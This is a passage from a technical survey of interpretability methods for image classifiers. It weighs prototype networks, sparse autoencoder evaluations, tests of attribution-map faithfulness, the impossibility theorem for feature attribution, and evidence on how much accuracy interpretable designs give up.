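Soria and colleagues also tried listing pairs of an image location and a prototype, and used geometry to bound the similarities of the pairs they left out. For example, if a location's vector is 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype is 4 units from a second, the vector must be between 3 and 5 units from the second. On CIFAR-10, this shortened the average list from 41 prototypes to 9 pairs. On CUB, guaranteeing the model's prediction took 671 pairs when the prediction was correct and all 98,000 when it was wrong.

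Their conclusion that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading seems too strong. The guarantee has to cover every combination of similarities within the limits, including many that no photograph would produce, so ten prototypes may predict the class reliably in practice even when they don't guarantee it. Researchers could check this by finding real photographs with nearly the same ten strongest matches and counting how often the model classifies them differently. Still, it's hard to call a decision transparent if guaranteeing it takes 239 prototypes.

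In 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to other designs. On CUB, the lists averaged 18 prototypes for PIP-Net, 58 for TesNet, 67 for ProtoPool and 314 for a newly trained ProtoPNet, though the numbers varied widely between photographs. PIP-Net's lists are short because its class weights are never negative and mostly zero, and no similarity can exceed 1, so prototypes missing from the list can add only a limited amount to another class. Shorter lists are a good reason to use such a final layer, but they don't make the prototypes themselves any clearer.

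### Random features that pass the usual tests

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild a network's activations and how easily people can describe their features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good results on these measures show that training has found the right features.

The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71 per cent of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions. The best, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. When every direction was equally common,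 the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variation.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random baselines. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, another froze the encoder's, and a third let each direction move only while its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above. On activations from language models, the baselines scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a known concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's behaviour.

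The baselines aren't entirely random. An autoencoder with a fixed decoder still learns when to activate each feature, and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful one. So the comparison doesn't prove that trained features are meaningless, but it does show that high scores on these measures are poor evidence that training discovered the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also cite studies in which the learned features depended heavily on random starting weights and training settings.

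### Editing one attribute at a time

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter test for images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of CUB and COCO photographs, and matched each labelled attribute or object to up to three features. A match scores well if the features are active in most photographs that show the attribute or object and in few others. Suppose ten photographs show a striped belly, and one feature is active in six of them and in no other photographs. Its F1 score, which balances these two requirements, is 0.75. Adding a second feature active in only the other four raises the combined score to 1.

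A feature can match a label without responding to the labelled thing. One feature matched to "sports ball" was also highly active for a tennis photograph with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. In 2,534 pairs, one kind of object disappears from a COCO scene. The score for an edit is

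$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each term is the average change in whether the matched features are active, for the attribute added and the attribute removed. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 40 per cent of the pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 30 per cent, the score is $0.4 - (-0.3) = 0.7$.

Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero on this test, and trained autoencoders scored clearly higher. Monosemanticity, the main measure Jacquier and colleagues used to evaluate their penalties, barely distinguished trained features from random ones. The improvements they reported in monosemanticity are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and their check against class labels matters more.

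Trained features still fell well short of linear classifiers fitted to the labels on the same embeddings. Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. For the top-k autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of birds, the matches improved up to 2,048 features, but the editing score peaked early and then dropped sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. That may not apply to autoencoders trained on millions of images, because the bird dataset, CUB, is small, and two of the other designs rebuilt unseen bird photographs less accurately as their dictionaries grew.

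The features were also not fully selective. When an edit changed one attribute of a bird, the features matched to each unchanged attribute still switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases. That seems high for features that should isolate one property, though Klotz and colleagues consider it low. Faulty edits explain some of these switches, since a blind check rejected about 11 per cent of the bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter. Another feature, matched to "orange upperparts", also responded to orange on the underparts.

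### Descriptions that predict activity

Edited photographs can test only the concepts that somebody has labelled. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead test whether any short description captures what a feature does. For each feature, they

1. divide images into a 4-by-4 grid and have a vision-language model caption every cell;
2. give a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate the feature, together with its activity in each cell, and ask for the common concept;
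3. give the model this description and the captions from ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity in each cell;
4. compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, backbone and dataset, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders explained 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. The correlations may be low partly because the captions omit a lot of visual detail. The captions do carry some information, since shuffling them reduced the score in one test from 0.35 to −0.01. In a user study, people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's. But the study covered only two features and 14 usable images, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

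Which autoencoder was best also depended on the measure. The combination with the highest monosemanticity, 0.106, had a description score of 0.16, while the one with the highest description score, 0.43, had a monosemanticity of 0.001. If a researcher reports only one measure, the choice of measure can therefore determine which design looks most interpretable.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

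Researchers often name a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. But in a vision transformer, a feature can be active in one patch because of something in another. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they named "despair", which was most active on a patch of bare floor. That activation depended on a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and the feature was active only when the image also contained a frowning face.

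They find such evidence by attributing the feature's activity to each patch of the image. To check the result, they insert the original patches into a blank image one by one, highest attribution first. In every layer they tested, this restored the feature's activity faster than inserting the most active patches first.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by eye. Some features were most active in patches away from whatever caused them. These were rare in the early layers and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent. So looking at active patches seems to work for most features, but it fails more often for abstract ones such as "three" or "knight in armour". This complicates the penalties that Liao and colleagues use to keep features within coherent regions, because scattered activity may mean either that a feature is confused or that the network stores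 a clear concept away from the object.

These tests haven't yet been combined in the most informative way. Klotz and colleagues compared trained features with completely untrained ones, which are easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained baselines. A stronger experiment would train ordinary autoencoders and those baselines on the same large image collection, and have people describe the features of both from attribution maps as well as active patches. Other people would then edit photographs to add or remove whatever each description mentions. If the trained features followed the edits much more reliably than the baselines, that would be good evidence that training finds concepts in the backbone. Otherwise, we could infer little from their convincing pictures about what the autoencoder had learned.

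## Whether attribution maps report what the model used

Researchers use attribution maps to explain whole classifiers, check concept scores and interpret sparse autoencoder features. All these uses assume that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computed. A map can be plausible, meaning that it looks right to people, without being faithful. If a network recognises gulls by the sea behind them, a faithful map highlights the water, while a map that outlines the gull is plausible but unfaithful.

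Attribution maps of natural photographs can't be checked against a correct map, because nobody has one. An annotator can outline the bird, but the outline only shows what a person would use. The network's arithmetic can be inspected in full, but there are several ways to reduce it to one number per region. In the earlier example, the sparrow's head and wing together gave a score of 5. The head's contribution is 4 if measured by covering it on the complete bird, 2 if measured by revealing it alone, and 3 according to SHAP, and all three numbers are true of the network.

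Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see, such as which reference image to use or what replaces a missing feature.

### Deletion and insertion curves

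The most common test of faithfulness removes pixels in the order of their attributions, highest first, and records the probability $P$ of the predicted class $c$. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The deletion score is the area under this curve,

$$\text{Del} = \int_0^1 P\big(c \mid x_{\setminus f}\big)\, df$$

where $x_{\setminus f}$ is the image without the top fraction $f$ of its pixels. Suppose a network gives "gull" a probability of 0.9 for the full photograph, then 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 after losing 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the pixels. If we join these points with straight lines, the average heights of the four strips are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area is $0.25 \times 1.0 = 0.25$. If the pixels disappear in random order and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.5. Lower is better. The insertion score starts from a blank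 image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so there a larger area is better.

The main difficulty is that removing a pixel means replacing it with something else. A black patch over a gull's wing hides the wing, but it also adds a black shape with sharp edges, unlike anything in the training photographs. The probability may fall because the wing mattered or because the image has become strange, and we can't tell which from the curve. Blurring the wing instead leaves some of its colour and outline visible.

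Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, show how much the choice of fill can matter. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on wafer maps, which record the faulty chips on a disc of silicon. They explained three of the networks with Grad-CAM and the fourth, the vision transformer ViT-Tiny, with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information from each patch reaches the classifier. They also applied RISE to all four. RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network confident. The table gives deletion scores.

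| Network and its own method | Own method, black fill | Own method, blurred fill | RISE, black fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With black fill, attention rollout looks about twice as faithful as Grad-CAM, but with blurring, ResNet-18 has the best score and ViT-Tiny is close to the worst. Jia and colleagues prefer black for wafers because zero already means "no chip here", and because a blurred cluster of faulty chips may still be recognisable. Black seems right for wafers, but a photograph of a bird has no colour that means "nothing here".

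RISE did best by a wide margin, but the test favours it because RISE finds important pixels by blanking out parts of the image, and the test also blanks out pixels. Its advantage also didn't carry over to MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects, where it scored 0.886 for ResNet-18, compared with 0.413 for Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a property of the network, the explanation method and the fill together, so it would make little sense to call Grad-CAM faithful without specifying the network and the fill.

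The audit also shows that a stable map isn't necessarily faithful. For ResNet-18, Grad-CAM put a nearly identical blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. The average rank correlation between its maps and the positions of the faulty chips was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for attention rollout. But when Jia and colleagues slightly rotated, shifted or added noise to the wafers, Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 were about as stable on average as attention rollout's. A map that doesn't depend on most of the image will change little when the image does, which is another reason to be cautious about the stability metric that Plumb and colleagues used.

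Deleting single pixels is also a fairer test of some maps than of others. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) argue in *NObSP* that it is too fine a test for coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, and they delete whole regions instead. They add that no single measure is neutral between families of methods.

### Fragile networks and normalised scores

Maps from different networks are also hard to compare, because some networks lose confidence faster than others whichever pixels are removed. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning (setting most of a network's weights to zero) makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. Zhang trained the pruned networks further to recover accuracy, and gave an unpruned control the same training. Zhang computed deletion and insertion scores on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated both tests with the pixels in random order. The gains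 in the table are improvements over that random order.

| Network | Deletion score | Deletion gain | Insertion score | Insertion score ÷ confidence | Insertion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 0.18 | 0.599 | 0.770 | 0.20 |
| Further training only | 0.210 | 0.18 | 0.708 | 0.790 | 0.32 |
| 70% of weights pruned | 0.180 | 0.14 | 0.662 | 0.766 | 0.35 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 0.084 | 0.01 | 0.354 | 0.577 | 0.26 |

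Zhang concludes that the most heavily pruned network has by far the lowest deletion score because the network is fragile, not because its maps are more faithful. Deleting pixels at random from its input images already gives a score of 0.093, and deleting them in the order the map ranks them lowers the score by only 0.01.

Insertion gives yet another ranking. The most heavily pruned network has the lowest score, both plain and divided by its confidence in the complete image, but its gain over random order is larger than the original network's. Further training without any pruning raised the plain insertion score from 0.599 to 0.708, partly because it raised the network's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89. Without this control, one could easily credit pruning with an effect of the additional training.

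Subtracting the random score also favours networks with high random scores. A deletion score can't fall below zero, so the gain can't exceed the random score, which is 0.394 for the original network but only 0.093 for the most heavily pruned one. As a share of the random score, the gain is 45 per cent for the original network, 43 per cent at 70 per cent pruning and 10 per cent at 90 per cent. On this measure, the lighter pruning barely affected the maps, whereas the plain gain fell by almost a quarter. We can be fairly confident that the heaviest pruning gives poor deletion results, because they are poor under both corrections. The comparison of networks on wafers has the same weakness, although applying RISE to all four networks partly controls for it.

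### Retraining and synthetic birds

If accuracy falls because the network wasn't trained on blanked-out images, researchers can train one on them. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) blanks out the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures how far accuracy falls. If it falls further than when random pixels are blanked out, that is evidence in favour of the attribution method.

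However, the maps explain the original network, not the new one. Suppose the original network recognises a species only by its beak, and the maps correctly highlight the beak. With the beaks blanked out, the new network can learn to use the wings, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct maps fail the test. Photographs contain plenty of such redundant evidence. Vandenhirtz and Vogt's classifier, for example, lost little accuracy with only a fifth of the pixels. The blanked-out areas can also reveal the class, because their positions depend on the original network's prediction. This is the encoding problem that Jethani and colleagues found in learned selectors.

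Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid the second network by training the first one to handle missing parts. They built a dataset of 50,500 computer-drawn birds from 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible. The drawing program can leave out any of these parts and draw the background behind it, so the image has no black patch. Some training images lack parts, and for those, every species that has all the remaining parts counts as correct.

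For each test image, Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution inside each part and compare it with the fall in the class score when the program leaves that part out. A good explanation should give high correlations. They also

- keep only the parts that an explanation marks as important and check that the prediction stays the same;
- remove those parts and check that the prediction changes;
- compare explanations for two species and check that each highlights the parts specific to its own species;
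- remove background objects and check that the class score hardly moves.

The last check guards against networks that depend on the whole image, since a map that highlights everything would be faithful to such a network but useless. Hesse and colleagues convert every explanation into a list of part scores, which let them compare 24 combinations of networks and methods, including prototypes and BagNets as well as ordinary attribution maps.

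Hesse and colleagues measure a part's "true" importance by removing one part at a time, which, as they acknowledge, assumes that the parts act separately. For the sparrow described above, removing the head lowers the score by 4 points and removing the wing lowers it by 3, a total of 7 from a score of only 5. Turning a prototype match into part scores also takes some judgement. The birds are also simple cartoons. Adding real backgrounds and textured parts left the results largely unchanged because the networks learned to ignore these additions. But real photographs contain correlated attributes, hidden parts and misleading backgrounds that networks often use, so a method's rank on FunnyBirds may not hold for CUB.

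### Faithfulness to changes the model was trained for

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose making familiar changes part of the definition of faithfulness. On their account, an attribution is faithful only relative to a stated set of changes, such as hiding one part of the input, and it has to meet two conditions. One is agreement, meaning that the attribution predicts the effect of each change:

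$$\big|\Delta - \hat\Delta\big| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output, $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the attribution implies, and $\xi$ is a tolerance. The other is validity, meaning that training prepared the model for inputs changed in this way.

The earlier B-cos example fails the agreement condition, although its map accounts exactly for the score. According to the map, setting the second input to zero should change nothing, but doing so raises the output by 1.2.

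Madsen and colleagues developed the definition for language models, and their model meets the validity condition for hidden words because it learned by filling in hidden words. Among image models, a network trained on FunnyBirds meets it for missing parts, and Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X predictor meets it for random masks. An ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't meet it for black patches, so a deletion curve for that classifier would measure how it handles damaged images rather than what it used in the original.

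This definition removes an ambiguity, but it leaves most existing classifiers without any faithful attribution for blanked-out regions, and training them on masks would produce different classifiers. It is also unclear which changes count as familiar. Many training photographs show birds with their tails behind a branch, so a hidden tail is probably familiar, but a tail erased by an editing program might not be. The guarantee covers only the stated changes, so a map that correctly predicts the effect of removing the wing may give no information about the effect of turning it red.

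### Randomising the network

A much weaker requirement is that a map should depend on the network at all. For the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests this for neural networks by replacing the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or in a cascade through the whole network, and comparing the new maps with the old. Another version of the test compares the original maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. If the maps hardly change, they can't be showing what the original network learned.

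According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, didn't depend on the model's weights or training data. Such maps may only trace edges in the image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that an edge map can look coherent while having nothing to do with the model's decision.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value fails because pixels with a value of zero get zero attribution whatever the weights are. In an image of a white digit on black, the background therefore stays at zero and the shape of the digit remains. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a map in which a 3 is still visible after the weights are randomised, and proposes a modified version of the method in which the 3 disappears.

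Passing the randomisation test proves little, however. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map might then change because of the added noise, even if the original map showed nothing useful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports a low correlation between its maps before and after randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The low correlation isn't enough to show this, because if we reversed every map, so that the least important pixels became the most important, the paper's measure, absolute correlation, would be the same and the reversed maps would pass too.

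### Overlap with regions that experts marked

Many papers measure how well a map overlaps with an object or a box drawn by an expert. This mainly tests plausibility, and the results can differ from those of faithfulness tests. In the audit of industrial images, ViT-Tiny's maps had the highest overlap with the marked defects on MVTec AD, 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the other networks' own methods. They also had the worst deletion score, 0.770. Either the network used something besides the defect or the deletion test was misleading, and these two scores aren't enough to determine which.

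An overlap score says more about faithfulness if somebody first confirms that the model relied on the box. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, do this in a benchmark called MedGround-Bench. They started with three collections of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities, and asked six models that process images and text whether each abnormality was present. For each model, they kept an X-ray only if

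1. the model answered correctly;
2. its answer changed after an image generator had replaced the contents of the box with normal tissue;
3. its answer stayed the same after similar edits everywhere outside the box.

The edited images look like X-rays, so they should be less unusual inputs for the models than images with black patches. The procedure left 1,880 cases in which the models answered directly and 2,060 in which they reasoned step by step first.

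Most correct answers failed these checks. On the ImaGenome collection, the general-purpose model Gemma3-4B answered 85 per cent of the direct questions correctly, but only 3 per cent of all questions passed every check. For MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, the figures were 58 and 20 per cent. These failures don't prove that the models usually rely on the wrong tissue. Every question seems to concern an abnormality that is present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would often be right without using the image. A model could also keep its answer when the box changes because there is enough evidence outside it.

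Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 attribution methods on the remaining cases. The table shows how much some of the methods' maps for direct answers overlap with the experts' boxes, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
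| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap with the experts' boxes of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but it highlighted practically the whole X-ray. It covered at least 99.9 per cent of the boxes on average, and its overlap was no higher than its precision. Highlighting the entire image would give about the same overlap, which is roughly the share of the image that the boxes take up.

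The fixed threshold that turned maps into boxes might have put the other methods at a disadvantage, so Xiong and colleagues tuned it for three of them on separate X-rays. Average overlap over all cases rose from 13.2 to 26.4 per cent for integrated gradients, and reached 25.3 and 25.8 per cent for the other two. Gradient-weighted attention scores about 26.3 per cent when the three collections are weighted in the same way, so the three tuned methods did no better than a map of almost everything.

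MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method, marks out 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It blacks out each region and some combinations of them, then picks the region or combination whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It clearly did best, with an average overlap of 37.9 per cent. Its regions come from the ImaGenome collection, which may partly explain its large lead on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR it was only slightly ahead of occlusion.

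In MedFocus, blacking out regions worked better than editing them realistically, which gave 32.3 per cent, perhaps because a realistic edit can leave traces of the disease. So unfamiliar images don't always make an attribution method worse. Xiong and colleagues also found that blacking out the chosen region reduced the probability of the answer far more than blacking out an equal area elsewhere, a difference that a general reaction to black patches wouldn't explain.

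The benchmark confirms that a box was necessary for an answer, but the model may also have used other evidence, and a map that correctly showed this evidence would lose points. The benchmark also tends to exclude abnormalities that people judge from the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

### The impossibility theorem

Better tests can't remove every problem, because some questions can't be answered from the attributions. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in the score from the reference. Linearity means roughly that if a model is a sum of simpler functions, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

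Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can tell from attributions which of two claims about a model is true, for example that a slightly higher income would raise a loan applicant's predicted risk of default, or that it would lower that risk. For neural networks and other sufficiently flexible models, a user relying on a complete and linear method may do no better than guessing.

A model with one input shows why. Let the reference be 0 and the actual input 2, and compare

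$$f(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 1.5\\ 3 - x & \text{if } x > 1.5\end{cases}$$

Both functions equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the input an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising the input to 2.1 raises $f$ to 1.05 and lowers $g$ to 0.9. Any rule that uses only the attribution to predict whether the output rises or falls gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. With many inputs, linearity allows a similar argument about each one separately.

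The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients mislead people about every network, though Bilodeau and colleagues also demonstrate the problem in neural networks on real data. Completeness can still be used to find how much the score differs from the reference's. The plain gradient also avoids the problem for small enough changes: it is 0.5 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, which correctly gives the direction of each. For larger changes it can be badly wrong. If the input of $g$ falls from 2 to 0.5, the gradient predicts a score of 2.5, but the actual score is 0.5.

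The most reliable alternative is to skip the attributions and run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients once the question is stated precisely. One of their example questions is whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. A researcher can remove the watermark from some photographs, add it to others and count how often the predicted class changes. If the training set contained photographs both with and without the watermark, the edited ones should be fairly similar to the training data.

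## What the constraints cost in accuracy

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that very sparse models are about as accurate as complicated ones on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes. This contradicts the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and the many researchers who still expect interpretability to reduce accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires in New York from old and unreliable records, no complex method beat logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. The power engineers could understand the regression, so they could help the team find faults in the data, and the predictions became more accurate.

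On images, a constraint may also remove information that the task needs. For example, a model restricted to a list of bird attributes that leaves out the beak can't distinguish two species that differ only in their beaks, however well it is trained. This objection is compatible with Rudin's argument, which is about how simple a model can be when it can use every column of the data.

### The argument from many good models

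Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The informal argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is that a large set of accurate models often contains at least one that is interpretable. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. For a class of models $\mathcal F$, they define the Rashomon set as

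$$\hat R(\mathcal F, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \}$$

where $\hat L$ is the average loss on the training data, $\hat f$ is the best model in the class and $\theta$ is the additional loss we are willing to accept.

Suppose the class also contains simpler models. Semenova and colleagues assume that two models at distance $\delta$ from each other differ in loss by at most $K\delta$, and that every good model has a simple one within distance $\delta$. The simple model $f_1$ nearest to the best model then satisfies

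$$\hat L(f_1) \le \hat L(\hat f) + K\delta$$

so it belongs to the Rashomon set if $K\delta \le \theta$. They also prove that a larger set guarantees more of these simple models.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that simple models lie close to the good ones. Semenova and colleagues also consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all models. If 1 per cent of all models are good, a sample of 459 has a 99 per cent chance ($1 - 0.99^{459}$) of containing at least one. If only one in a million is good, the same chance requires a sample of about 4.6 million. But readable models aren't a random sample. Linear models on pixels share the same weaknesses, so if one is far from every good model, the others probably are too.

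### What it implies for images

Rudin attributes the Rashomon effect to noise. If a patient has a 30 per cent risk of dying, no model can predict the outcome correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. A rough model that puts the risk at 20 or 40 per cent also predicts survival, so it is right just as often. Photographs are different because the image nearly determines the label. A rough model that can't tell two warbler species apart loses accuracy that a better model would keep. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker on problems without noise, such as computer vision.

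Earlier work was more optimistic. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that vision networks have Rashomon sets too, because some interpretable networks were as accurate as unconstrained ones. The argument is only as strong as those accuracy comparisons. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that many domains have no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but the evidence it cites comes from tabular data.

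*Interpretable Machine Learning* also gives the rule of thumb that if very different algorithms do about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large. But on raw images, deep networks have "far superior performance to traditional interpretable models", as Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025). So the theory gives little reason to expect an accurate small tree on pixels, but it may still apply to the final stage of a network, which works on learned features.

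Donnelly and colleagues test this for ProtoPNet. They consider the full Rashomon set impossible to compute, so they fix the backbone and the prototypes and vary only the weights $w$ of the final layer. Near the best weights $w^*$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac12 (w - w^*)^\top H\, (w - w^*)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. Suppose there are two prototypes with best weights of 1 each, and

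$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large off-diagonal values mean the prototypes overlap. Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 1, but raising the second weight to 1.9 at the same time limits the increase to 0.19. If the off-diagonal values were zero, no change to the second weight could make up for the missing prototype.

On three datasets with six backbones each, Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 random prototypes per model in this way without losing test accuracy. Deleting the prototypes and refitting the final layer also preserved accuracy. This is good evidence that ProtoPNets have many equally good final layers. But they always started from a trained ProtoPNet, so the experiment can't show whether any of these models is as accurate as an unconstrained network.

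### Matched comparisons

The fairest available evidence comes from comparing a constrained and an unconstrained model with the same backbone on the same dataset. The table includes one method not yet described, from *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024), which converts a trained network into a B-cos network by changing its units, removing its biases and training it further. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, except for chest X-rays, where they are AUCs multiplied by 100. The changes are calculated before rounding.

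| Constraint | Source | Backbone | Dataset | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patches | Wienholt and colleagues | Same for both | Chest X-rays | 90.8 | 90.7 | −0.1 |
| B-cos from scratch | Böhle and colleagues | ResNet-50, short training | ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.9 | −0.2 |
| B-cos from scratch | Böhle and colleagues | ResNet-50, long training | ImageNet | 80.9 | 79.5 | −1.4 |
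| B-cos from scratch | Böhle and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 82.5 | 77.5 | −5.0 |
| Converted to B-cos | Arya and colleagues | ResNet-50, short training | ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.5 | +0.4 |
| Converted to B-cos | Arya and colleagues | ResNet-50, long training | ImageNet | 80.9 | 77.3 | −3.6 |
| Sparse final layer | Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.4 | −1.8 |
| Five features per class | Norrenbrock and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 72.8 | −3.3 |
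| Neural-backed tree | Wan and colleagues | EfficientNet | ImageNet | 77.2 | 76.6 | −0.6 |
| Label-free concepts | Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 72.0 | −4.2 |
| Two levels of concepts | Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.5 | −0.6 |
| ProtoQuant | Janusz and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.9 | 77.9 | −3.0 |
| ProtoQuant | Janusz and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 84.1 | 82.9 | −1.3 |
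| Sparse final layer | Xie and colleagues | ResNet | CUB | 76.7 | 76.0 | −0.7 |
| Label-free concepts | Xie and colleagues | ResNet | CUB | 76.7 | 74.3 | −2.4 |
| Two levels of concepts | Xie and colleagues | ResNet | CUB | 76.7 | 75.4 | −1.4 |
| Labelled concepts, joint | Koh and colleagues | Inception-v3 | CUB | 82.5 | 80.1 | −2.4 |
| ProtoPNet | Carretero and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 84.2 | 79.2 | −5.0 |
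| ProtoQuant | Janusz and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 88.4 | 87.6 | −0.8 |
| OPAL | Carretero and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 84.2 | 85.6 | +1.4 |

BagNet is missing because its ImageNet figure is top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels. On that measure, BagNet scored 2.5 points below VGG-16. ResNet-50 normally beats VGG-16, so restricting a ResNet-50 to 33-pixel patches, as BagNet does, probably lowers its top-5 accuracy by more than 2.5 points.

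None of the models in the table loses more than five points of accuracy. The table may understate the usual loss, though, since researchers tend to publish designs that stay accurate. The loss can also depend heavily on the backbone. Janusz and colleagues report that InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method, lost 13 points on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 but 1.3 with a ConvNeXt-Large.

### Weak baselines and poor training

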